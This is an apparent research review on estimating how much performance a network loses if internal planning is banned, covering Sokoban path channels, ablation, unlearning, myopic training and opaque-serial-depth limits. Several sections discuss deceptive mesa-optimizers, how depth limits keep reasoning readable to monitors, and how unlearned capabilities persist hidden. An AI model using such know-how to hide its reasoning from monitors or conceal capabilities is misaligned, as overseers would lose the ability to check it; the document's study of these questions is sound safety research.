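Planning tends to grow with scale, which is a reason not to rely on that impression. Larger Qwen models choose "an" more reliably and use planning features more. Maar and colleagues found planning even in their smallest models, though it was weaker there. It was also stronger in instruction-tuned models than in the corresponding base models. The growth isn't uniform. Llama 70B does not use the line break the way Gemma 27B does, and in path-finding, scale helps more with extra branches than with extra depth.

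Measuring how much accuracy small models lose when their planning is suppressed could therefore be badly misleading about large models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one noun in five needs "an". A small model that always writes "a" is right 80% of the time, and suppressing planning doesn't change its accuracy because it does no planning. A large model that plans perfectly is always right, but if it falls back on "a" when it can't plan, its accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. Testing several small models would not reveal this drop, since none of them would lose any accuracy.

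The path-finding results show such a plateau. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but reached the same depth. The 32-billion-parameter model, less than five times as large as the 7-billion one, reached two steps deeper. A researcher who had stopped at 7 billion parameters would have seen no growth in depth. The models also differ in their training, so size may not be the whole explanation.

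As with stronger chess networks, a language model that plans more wouldn't necessarily lose more performance without planning if its heuristics are also better. The studies of scale compare how much planning different models do, but they don't compare each model with one of the same size trained to work without planning.

The type of training may matter as much as size. In ordinary language-model training, the network predicts each word of an existing text, so if it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text still supplies the correct "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from the words it has already written, so it may benefit more from planning ahead. They did not test this idea. If it is right, experiments on models trained only to predict text would underestimate how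 much suppressing internal search harms models that have also had extensive reinforcement learning.

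## Cutting planning out of a trained network

The clearest case of planning learned by reinforcement learning is a small network that plays Sokoban. Researchers understand it well enough to locate and erase its plans, which makes it a good test of whether removing a learned computation is comparable to switching off a program. Because the network has no separate search program, removing its planning means damaging the network itself, and its score afterwards reflects that damage as well as the missing plan.

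### A network that learned to plan

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). In their Sokoban levels, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight-square area. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step.

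In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels. It learned from rewards alone, with no search program to choose its moves or supply training targets, and no simulator to consult. Unlike Leela's network, it could not have learned to look ahead by imitating a search.

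The network has three layers that run three times before each move, making nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer keeps 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The network carries all 96 channels over from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solves more levels when it processes the starting position several times before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a 4.7% gain from six of these "thinking steps" and a slight decline beyond 16. On levels the network solved only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

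The agent also delays without any prompting. It often walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. While the agent circled, its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other levels. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan.

The 4.7% gain measures only how much some extra planning time helps a network that already plans before every move, so it is a poor estimate of how much planning helps this network overall.

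Bush and colleagues read the plan by training probes to predict, for each square, whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Each probe used only the activations at that square, yet far outperformed a similar probe given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network began with an appealing but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

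In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations at a box's square could redirect the box in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5% of cases.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without a probe. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Other channels do the same for the agent. The researchers call these path channels and count 59: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly mark the targets, hold the next move or have no clear meaning.

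Knowing what the channels represent let the researchers work out from the network's weights how a plan develops:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight has more weight than turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them.
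4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights that extend a path can also remove it. In one test level, the path growing back from a target reached a junction, grew along the wrong branch and hit a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the branch and weakened it as far as the junction. The path then grew along the other branch and joined the one coming from the box. Forcing the number at the wall to be positive made the network draw its route through the wall.

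Some path channels hold moves more than about ten steps away, and these are not part of the competition between directions. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main mechanisms.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they had found no stored values for competing plans and the number of thinking steps a level needed was unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The group changed its view after finding the pruning and the competition between paths. The 2025 paper presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, as does a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural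 network that plans*.

The evidence for representation and causation is strong. The network also compares options, but these are directions on a square rather than complete plans, much as in the imaginary maze network that spreads distances over a grid. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path's strength works somewhat like an estimate of its value, but it does not include the 0.1-point penalty for each step. The network usually picks short paths because they connect first. When the researchers started it with two partly drawn paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-step path over the seven-step one. Even so, this is closer to internal search than anything researchers have shown in Leela's network or in language models.

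### Clearing the plan from memory

To measure how much the network relies on its path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped these channels from carrying information between steps. They set the stored values of the chosen channels to zero and had the network recompute them from a single observation. The channels still worked within a step but could not carry a plan to the next one.

| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate | Approximate solve rate afterwards |
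|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8% | 32% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4% | 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9% | 69% |

The last column gives each drop as a share of the original solve rate, which was 76.6% on these medium-difficulty levels in the 2024 paper. Clearing 37 path channels lowered the solve rate about four times as much as clearing 37 other channels, so the network depends on remembering its plan. But this doesn't show that a network without planning would solve 57.6% fewer levels.

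Much of the planning survived when the researchers cleared the path channels. Each of the nine layers of computation before a move can extend a path by about a square, so on an eight-by-eight board the network can redraw much of a short route every time. The other 37 channels also kept their memory and may have held some information about the plan.

The path channels seem to do more than store plans. Negative numbers in the channels for the next few moves help the network avoid pushing boxes into dead ends, which a heuristic could also do. The network probably also estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. Clearing these channels may therefore have disrupted abilities that don't depend on planning.

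The researchers did not retrain the network after clearing the channels either. Training had shaped its weights to continue the plan from the previous step, but now it had to start again before every move. An agent in this position might set off towards one box and then turn back for another. Even the intact agent wavered like this on a level with two equally good routes, taking three steps right before turning back and going left.

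The result also depends heavily on the method of ablation. In another test, the researchers replaced parts of the network's memory with their average values at the start of each step. Doing this to the cell state, one of two sets of numbers that each layer carries forward, reduced the solve rate by 21%. Doing it to the hidden state, which contains the path channels, left the network unable to solve any levels. This failure shows that the network can't work with those average values, but it doesn't show how many levels a network could solve with heuristics alone.

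Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a conventional network that keeps no memory between moves. It solved 59.4% of the medium levels, compared with 32% for the network with memory after its path channels were cleared. The conventional network has over twice as many parameters, and a probe showed that it still forms a plan at every move, so 59.4% doesn't measure performance without planning. But the comparison suggests that much of the harm from clearing the channels came from removing memory that the network had learned to rely on.

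### Two biases in opposite directions

Any attempt to measure the value of planning by ablation faces the same problems. Let C be the cost of a ban on internal planning, V(0,1) − V(0,0). Imagine a network that has just had all its planning cut out, with no chance to adapt. Let R be how much better the best network trained under the ban would perform. Let L be the performance that the ablated network still owes to leftover planning. If the original network is close to the best of its size, then

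measured drop = C + R − L

R covers both the heuristics a network would learn in place of planning and the repair of anything else the ablation damaged. The measured drop therefore overestimates C if the network fails to adapt, and underestimates it if some planning remains.

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a network solves 77% of levels before ablation and 32% afterwards, a drop of 45 percentage points. Suppose also that removing every trace of planning would leave it solving 10%, so L is 22 points. The cost of a ban still depends on how well the best network trained without planning would do:

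| Solve rate of the best network without planning | R | Cost of a ban, C | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 points | 17 points | 45 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 57 points | 45 points |

A more thorough ablation would reduce L but would probably do more damage to the rest of the network, while a gentler one would have the opposite problem. Without retraining, researchers can't tell how far the two biases cancel out.

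These biases are small or absent when developers switch off an external search program, because the program is removed completely and the network is undamaged. The network may be slightly unsuited to playing alone, but the self-play training in *Beyond Search-Imitation* suggests that this shortfall is small. The drop in strength after switching off tree search is therefore a fairly unbiased measure of what the search contributed. Since ablating learned planning doesn't give a similarly unbiased measure, the two drops aren't interchangeable, even if they are the same size.

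### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablation can also have too little effect because other parts of the network make up for the missing one. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was switched off, a later layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models after removing single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

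Leela's chess network has a partial backup of this kind, in the layer after the look-ahead connection that Sandmann and colleagues cut. A recurrent network can also repair its plan over time. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's activations to control a box's direction for four steps. When the edits stopped, the network switched from the imposed route to a shorter one it had found. Clearing its plan once would therefore probably do little harm, because the network could form a new one within a few steps.

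There is less sign of backup among the path channels themselves, even though the network has several for each direction. Clearing 37 of the 59 (63%) caused 72% of the full drop. If the remaining channels had compensated effectively, it should have caused much less than 63%.

If self-repair replaces the removed planning with heuristics, the measured drop in performance comes closer to the drop a ban would cause, because a network trained under the ban would rely on heuristics too. If another planning mechanism takes over instead, the network still plans, so the measured drop underestimates the effect of a ban.

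### Unlearning and the model that never learned

Unlearning means training a model further so that it loses one capability but keeps the others. The rest of the network can adjust during this training, which might solve the problem of adaptation, but it is hard to make sure that the capability is really gone.

Researchers compare the result with an oracle model. The oracle has the same design but never learned the capability, because its developers removed everything directly related to it from the training data. For planning, the oracle would be the best network trained without internal planning, and its performance is V(0,0).

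Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave like an oracle while differing from it internally. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

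The difference appeared when both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model regained its Korean quickly, while the oracle learned much more slowly. The same thing happened when the goal was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. However, a network that started from random weights and learned from the oracle's outputs later picked up the unwanted capability about as slowly as the oracle did.

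In practice, developers who want to remove a capability seldom have an oracle. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the capability with standard unlearning methods and trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. This distillation made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. They also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

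new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

An α of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while an α of 1 replaces them entirely with noise. The constant β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers most of its useful abilities. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% of the computation needed to train from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

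The method worked less cleanly at removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Relearning became slower, but scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since it used data amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. If so, part of the loss comes from unfinished repair rather than from removing the capability.

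Distillation may not work as well for removing planning. A student can match a teacher that writes only English without learning Korean, but planning would help it match a teacher that plays Sokoban well, however the teacher chose its moves. If unlearning had only hidden the teacher's planning, or replaced it with good heuristics, the student might still learn to plan as the easiest way to match those moves. Look-ahead can develop in a network trained to imitate moves, as it did in Leela's.

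### Suppression without deletion

Other experiments show that a network can retain a capability it no longer displays. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three-billion-parameter language models unlearn facts about celebrities. Several common methods reduced accuracy on these facts to zero. The researchers then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Llama 3.2's accuracy on those remaining facts rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on the method. Even retraining on 1,000 unrelated instructions raised it to between 14% and 33%.

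To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. Unlearning had mostly strengthened the neurons that lowered it and had done less to weaken those that raised it. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the network, but newly suppressed. When they penalised this kind of suppression during unlearning, less of the knowledge returned after retraining, though accuracy still rose to about 15%.

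*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied the problem in networks small enough to trace every feature. Each network compressed 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructed the features from them. In the main test, two features shared one internal direction with opposite signs. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one of these features while its internal representation stayed fixed.

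Recovery was measured by how often the network's output was higher for a random input with the feature than for one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After suppression, the score was 0.505, and the feature seemed to have gone. Restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised the score to 0.815, close to the level before suppression in a matching group of networks.

Deleting the feature's internal direction kept the feature from coming back, but more than doubled the error on the other feature that used the same direction. Suppression left the feature recoverable, so this small example shows both biases of ablation.

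When the researchers let the internal representation change and trained only the other outputs, the hidden feature faded. A simple probe then did no better than chance, but a more flexible one still scored 0.718, down from 0.931. A probe that finds no plan is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped planning. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but the example shows that a feature can survive even when the output no longer shows it or a simple probe fails to find it.

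### No set of examples for planning

Unlearning methods need examples of what the model should forget. One common method trains the model to do worse on those examples and keep doing well on others. This works reasonably well for Korean text or multiplication problems because people can tell which examples belong in which group.

Planning is different because no set of training examples isolates it. A network can handle the walls, boxes and dead ends in any Sokoban level by planning, by heuristics or by both, and a good push looks the same in the training data either way. Removing the levels that need long plans would also remove chances to learn good heuristics for difficult positions, and the remaining levels could still teach the network to plan.

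Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about skills that generalize beyond their training examples. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without it. Suppose a model improves at mathematics by training on another model's written reasoning, and its developer later has to remove that influence. The model could refuse every question from the data and still reason better on new problems. Yoon and colleagues call this improvement a derived capability. The developer could identify it by comparing the model with one retrained without the data, but for planning it isn't clear which data to leave out.

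Treating solutions to hard levels as the examples to forget may not solve this problem, because a network can learn to fail on those levels and still plan, just as the bilingual model learned to produce the oracle's outputs and kept its Korean. The resulting score also would not measure how much worse the network performs without planning, because training would have pushed it to fail on all of those levels, including any that a network without planning could have solved with good heuristics.

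Training could instead target the internal signs of planning, such as the Sokoban network's path channels. This avoids having to choose examples, and the network could keep learning to solve levels. However, the reward for solving them would still favour planning, so the network might come to represent its plans in channels that the training did not target.

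## Training networks so that planning does not develop

Since cutting planning out of a trained network gives an unclear measurement, the alternative is to keep planning from developing. Two restrictions during training come close to what Hubinger and colleagues proposed. Myopic training removes the reward for preparing for later outputs, and a depth limit restricts how many steps a network can compute in sequence. Researchers have measured how much myopic training harms small language models. For depth, they have measured how much sequential computation current designs allow, but not how much a limit would reduce performance.

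### Blocking the reward for preparation

When a language model predicts a token, it can read the activations it computed at earlier tokens. These often contain information that is useful much later, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps with the next word and with most of the words after it, so the network would represent this even if training didn't reward preparing for later words.

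Ordinary training rewards both. If the model predicts token 10 badly, training traces the error back through the activations at earlier positions and adjusts the weights so that those positions supply more useful information. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i. The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to count each use separately. The training signal is then the sum of

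∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over all pairs with i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve each prediction directly. The terms with i < j change earlier computation for the benefit of later predictions, and these are what encourage pre-caching. A 64-token sequence has 64 terms of the direct kind and 2,016 that reach back to earlier positions.

Myopic training blocks gradients from later positions to earlier ones by giving each position a copy of the earlier activations that gradients can't pass through. The network can still learn to make better use of those activations, but an error at token 10 no longer trains it to compute something more useful for that token at position 3. After training, the network runs like any other transformer.

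Wu and colleagues call weights θ̃ myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Here θ̃ produces the past activations and θ makes the present prediction. A network is myopic if no other weights would predict the next token better, on average, from the same past activations. The myopia gap is the lowest loss of any myopic network minus the lowest loss of any network of the same design. It has the same form as V(0,1) − V(0,0), the performance lost by banning internal search, except that the ban is on preparing for later tokens.

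Training one network each way gives only an estimate of this gap. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a myopic solution, but they assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which real networks don't have.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should matter. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on.

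A two-layer transformer can solve this task by computing and storing sin(10x) as each number x arrives, even though the result isn't useful at that position. When the switch is on, the second layer adds up ten stored values. Without them, a network must compute the whole sum from ten raw numbers in one layer, which is much harder for a network of this size.

| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a stored value is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
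|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little, and at p = 1 they learned nothing useful. Probes found sin(10x) in the first layer of the ordinary networks. Even at p = 0.01, these networks learned to prepare values they would rarely use.

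Preparation can therefore account for nearly all of a network's performance on a task. However, a stored sine doesn't represent a future action, and the network doesn't choose between options, so the myopia gap also includes preparation unrelated to planning.

### The gap in language models

Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 networks from random weights on 4.6 million 64-token sequences of ordinary text. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

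| Network | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic network typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability, but it kept 94% of the improvement from reading earlier tokens. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what the network gains from its earlier computation.

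The small gap between the two networks could have hidden a large trade-off, with the ordinary network giving up a lot of accuracy early in a text for slightly larger gains later. The myopic network, which could devote all its computation to the next token, did predict better at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on. To measure how much the ordinary network was giving up, Wu and colleagues trained another network that read the ordinary network's past activations but had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so the ordinary network was giving up very little.

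This comparison avoids a problem with the Sokoban ablations, which gave the network no chance to adapt after losing its path channels. Here, both networks started from random weights and trained on the same data, so the myopic one had all of its training to find other ways of predicting well.

Wu and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They started all eight from ordinary pretrained checkpoints because their 10 million sequences of 64 tokens were too few to train the larger models from random weights.

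Those checkpoints may already have learned to pre-cache. Myopic training stops rewarding pre-caching but doesn't penalise it, so some may survive and make the gap too small. The models may also have had too little training to replace what they lost, which would make the gap too large. Both biases could vary with model size, since the largest model received eight times as many updates as the smallest, though with a lower learning rate. The gap's growth with model size fits with the stronger planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in larger Qwen models, but it is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. Even the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

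### Search in the service of the next token

Myopic training does not discourage a network from searching within one forward pass if the search improves the current prediction. Much of the planning that researchers have found is of this kind. For example, a model that represents "accountant" in order to choose "an" is using a future word to predict the current one. Myopic training would still reward this as long as the model could work out "accountant" at that position or from breadcrumbs, which are features that earlier positions computed for their own predictions.

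Leela's chess network produces its move in one forward pass and has no later token to prepare for, so myopic training would leave its look-ahead intact. The equivalent for the Sokoban network would be to block gradients between moves. This would remove an incentive to store plans, but the network could still form a new plan before every move. Reinforcement learning would encourage this, because it credits each move with the rewards that follow.

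Myopic training can also remove computation that involves no search. In tests on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found evidence that networks rely on pre-caching to use filler tokens. A myopic model might therefore lose the benefit that some language models get from filler, whether they use the extra computation to plan or to do arithmetic.

The myopia gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much suppressing internal planning would raise the loss. As an invented example, suppose that 0.10 of GPT-2's measured gap of 0.12 came from losing preparation unrelated to planning, and that planning within single passes still lowered the myopic network's loss by 0.05. If these effects add up, removing all planning and nothing else would raise the loss by 0.07, which is the remaining 0.02 of the gap plus 0.05. If planning within single passes lowered the loss by 0.30 instead, removing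 all planning would raise it by 0.32, but the measured gap would still be 0.12.

### Counting steps in sequence

A limit on sequential computation would restrict search within a forward pass as well. To set one, developers need a way to count sequential steps. Layers are a poor unit because the amount of computation in a layer varies between designs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead breaks the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and counts the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three sequential steps, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

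Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of serial steps between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

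Opaque serial depth, which measures how much sequential computation a model can do between tokens, was designed for monitoring. If that amount is limited, the model has to write out any longer chain of reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Limiting opaque serial depth would therefore resemble a ban on internal search alone, because the model could still search in its written reasoning.

In a standard transformer, opaque serial depth grows mainly with the number of layers, but some other designs allow far more. For example, a model that feeds its final activations back in as input for 1,000 steps, instead of writing tokens, has about 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

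*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out which points in a model's computation should count as interpretable. The model must have started out producing human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Its developers must not have expanded the possible outputs beyond that material, or changed the model so that it treats those outputs as another kind of data. Anyone who knows the design and the training recipe can apply these rules before training starts, so a developer could enforce a depth limit without having to detect search in the finished network.

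For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. They found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000. That may change with designs that repeat layers several times before producing a token. After reports that GPT-6 Astra might use such a design, OpenAI's chief scientist said that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it.

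The requirement that people can interpret a point makes a big difference for Google's DiffusionGemma, which generates a block of text by revising all its tokens repeatedly. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a set of vectors that record other likely choices. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated bounds for the maximum of 48 revisions:

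| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the largest figure to about a third. Engels and colleagues could restrict the vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position without reducing performance, and argue that people can interpret much of this information. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep, because it did not learn to produce these vectors as material that humans can understand.

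The 23,571 figure may be right for monitoring, but the higher one matters more for limiting search, because DiffusionGemma can carry a computation through all 48 revisions even if no one can read the intermediate states.

### Why a depth limit is a blunt tool

A strict limit on network depth would restrict many sequential computations besides search. In long calculations, logical deductions and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin, each step depends on the result of the one before. Comparing a shallow network with a deep one would therefore not isolate the value of search, and neither did the layer-by-layer ratings of Leela's network.

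A depth limit also does little to stop a network from comparing many options in parallel. If the network evaluates 1,024 moves at once, it can find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparisons, which add only about ten steps to the depth. The number of options it can evaluate at once depends mostly on its width, which the limit hardly restricts. By the approximation above, a network with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 has a depth of 4,920 when it processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the number of layers would double that depth, but doubling the width would add only about 5%.

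Width can replace some of the sequential steps in planning. The imaginary maze network that spreads distances over an eight-by-eight grid compares up to four neighbours and adds one in each update. This takes three steps, so a 30-square route needs about 90. Another network could store the distance between every pair of squares. It would first find all routes of up to two squares, then join pairs of these into routes of up to four, and continue doubling until it covered routes of 32 squares after five rounds. Each round takes one step to add distances and six to choose the best of 64 possible midpoints, so the total is about 35 steps. The network would have to hold 4,096 numbers instead of 64, and training might never produce this method, but the limit on sequential steps would not rule it out.

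Other kinds of planning probably can't be compressed this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which actions can have random outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of reasonable size and very low depth can solve these problems in general. The result concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger, so it can't be used to work out how much planning fits into 11,662 steps. The Sokoban network plans with only nine layers of computation before each move.

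A depth limit restricts what a network could compute, and training determines how the network uses that capacity. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers can train a model to compress several steps of written reasoning into one forward pass without making the model deeper. Such a model could do more internal planning while staying under the same limit.

A depth limit that preserves a network's accuracy may also fail to prevent planning. Among the small chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained, those with eight layers solved about as many puzzles as those with 32. Limiting the networks to eight layers would have caused almost no loss in accuracy, but nobody knows whether it would have removed any look-ahead.

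### Whether the smallest circuit could be a mesa-optimizer

Besides setting a limit, developers could reward a network for using as little computation as possible. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this would be enough to avoid "daemons", mesa-optimizers that perform a task well only because doing so serves some other goal, and that might stop when circumstances change. The conjecture is that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a daemon.

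The argument is that a daemon does unnecessary work, because it has to determine whether performing well would serve its goal before it performs the task. A circuit that skipped this reasoning would be smaller and perform the task equally well. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* extends the conjecture to other measures, including circuit depth, and states it in terms of deception.

If the conjecture is true, a ban on daemons need not reduce performance. For the best circuit of a given size, the smallest circuit that performs equally well also fits within that size and, by the conjecture, is not a daemon. This argument doesn't extend to search in general. Reasoning about whether to do the task would make the circuit larger without helping it do the task, but search may be the most compact way of doing it.

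*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a counterexample to the idea that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks won't be deceptive. Suppose a circuit has to handle many tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training examples". The smallest circuit that handles them all may contain a learning procedure that searches for a good model for each task and then runs it. These models don't have to be as small as possible, even though the whole circuit is. If the procedure produces a deceptive model for even one task, the circuit will behave deceptively on that task.

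The counterexample depends on the smallest circuit searching for a model. In the discussion of Hubinger's argument, one commenter objected that the circuit could contain good rules for each task directly, since learning is what we do when we don't know those rules. Hubinger replied that storing a solution for each task takes more space as the number of tasks grows, while one learning procedure can serve them all. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* supports the commenter's objection, claiming that search is rarely the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

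In a different counterexample, a circuit has to predict the moves of an opponent who chooses them by search. If there are too many situations to store an answer for each, the smallest accurate circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's search. An opponent who knew how the circuit was trained could play predictably in the training games and differently later, which would mislead anyone who relied on the circuit's predictions.

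Small size and low depth also favour different solutions. A table with an answer for every possible 30-bit input has about a billion entries, but looking one up takes only about 30 sequential steps. Minimising depth alone therefore favours stored answers, which need no search when the network runs, whereas minimising size favours computing the answers, possibly by searching. Hubinger and colleagues drew a similar contrast between penalising computation time and preferring short programs.

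Neither version of the conjecture applies directly to a network trained under a depth limit. The conjecture is about the smallest or shallowest circuit that reaches a given level of performance, but a network under a depth limit can use any amount of computation up to the maximum, and ordinary training does not reward using less. If the limit allows more computation than the task requires, the network could use the excess for the kind of reasoning that the smallest circuit would leave out.

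## Experiments that could estimate the cost

Neither blocking preparation for later outputs nor limiting depth measures V(0,0), the performance of the best network that does no internal planning. Blocking preparation leaves some planning intact, and limiting depth removes much besides planning. An experiment that measured V(0,0) would have to give a network every opportunity to replace planning with heuristics, then show that the network had not found another way to plan.

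Six proposed designs could do at least part of this. Researchers have tried pieces of them, often on capabilities other than planning, but apparently nobody has run one in full.

| Proposed design | What researchers have tried | What it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train networks for all four combinations of external and internal search | Turning external search on and off, in training and in play | Whether the two kinds of search are substitutes |
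| Erase the plan, then retrain with planning blocked | Erasure in a Sokoban network, without retraining | How much of the drop after erasure is a real cost |
| Train a fresh network to copy the retrained one | The same step after unlearning a language or arithmetic | Whether the score relies on remnants of the old planner |
| Steer planning into a removable part during training | The same method for languages, biology and cheating on tests | The cost in networks too large to take apart by hand |
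| Vary the number of sequential steps | Varying depth in chess and path-finding networks | How the cost grows as the limit tightens |
| Vary the number of different tasks | Training on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, with internal planning unrestricted | Where a ban is cheap and where it is expensive |

### Four kinds of network in one small game

Sokoban suits the most direct design because small networks learn to plan in it without a search program, researchers know what their plans look like, and a simulator for external search is easy to write. The experimenter would train networks from random weights in each of the four conditions, with or without tree search during play and with or without a restriction on internal planning. Every network would have the same number of parameters and train on the same levels. Solve rates averaged over several random starts would fill the table, and their differences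 would give D, which is negative if the two kinds of search are substitutes.

A program that searches 100 positions per move calls the network 100 times per move, so with equal computation it plays about a hundredth as many training moves as a program without search. If both play the same number of moves, the searching program uses far more computation. Whether to match computation or moves affects the measured value of external search, but it matters less for the measured effect of banning internal search, because that comparison is between two networks with the same search program.

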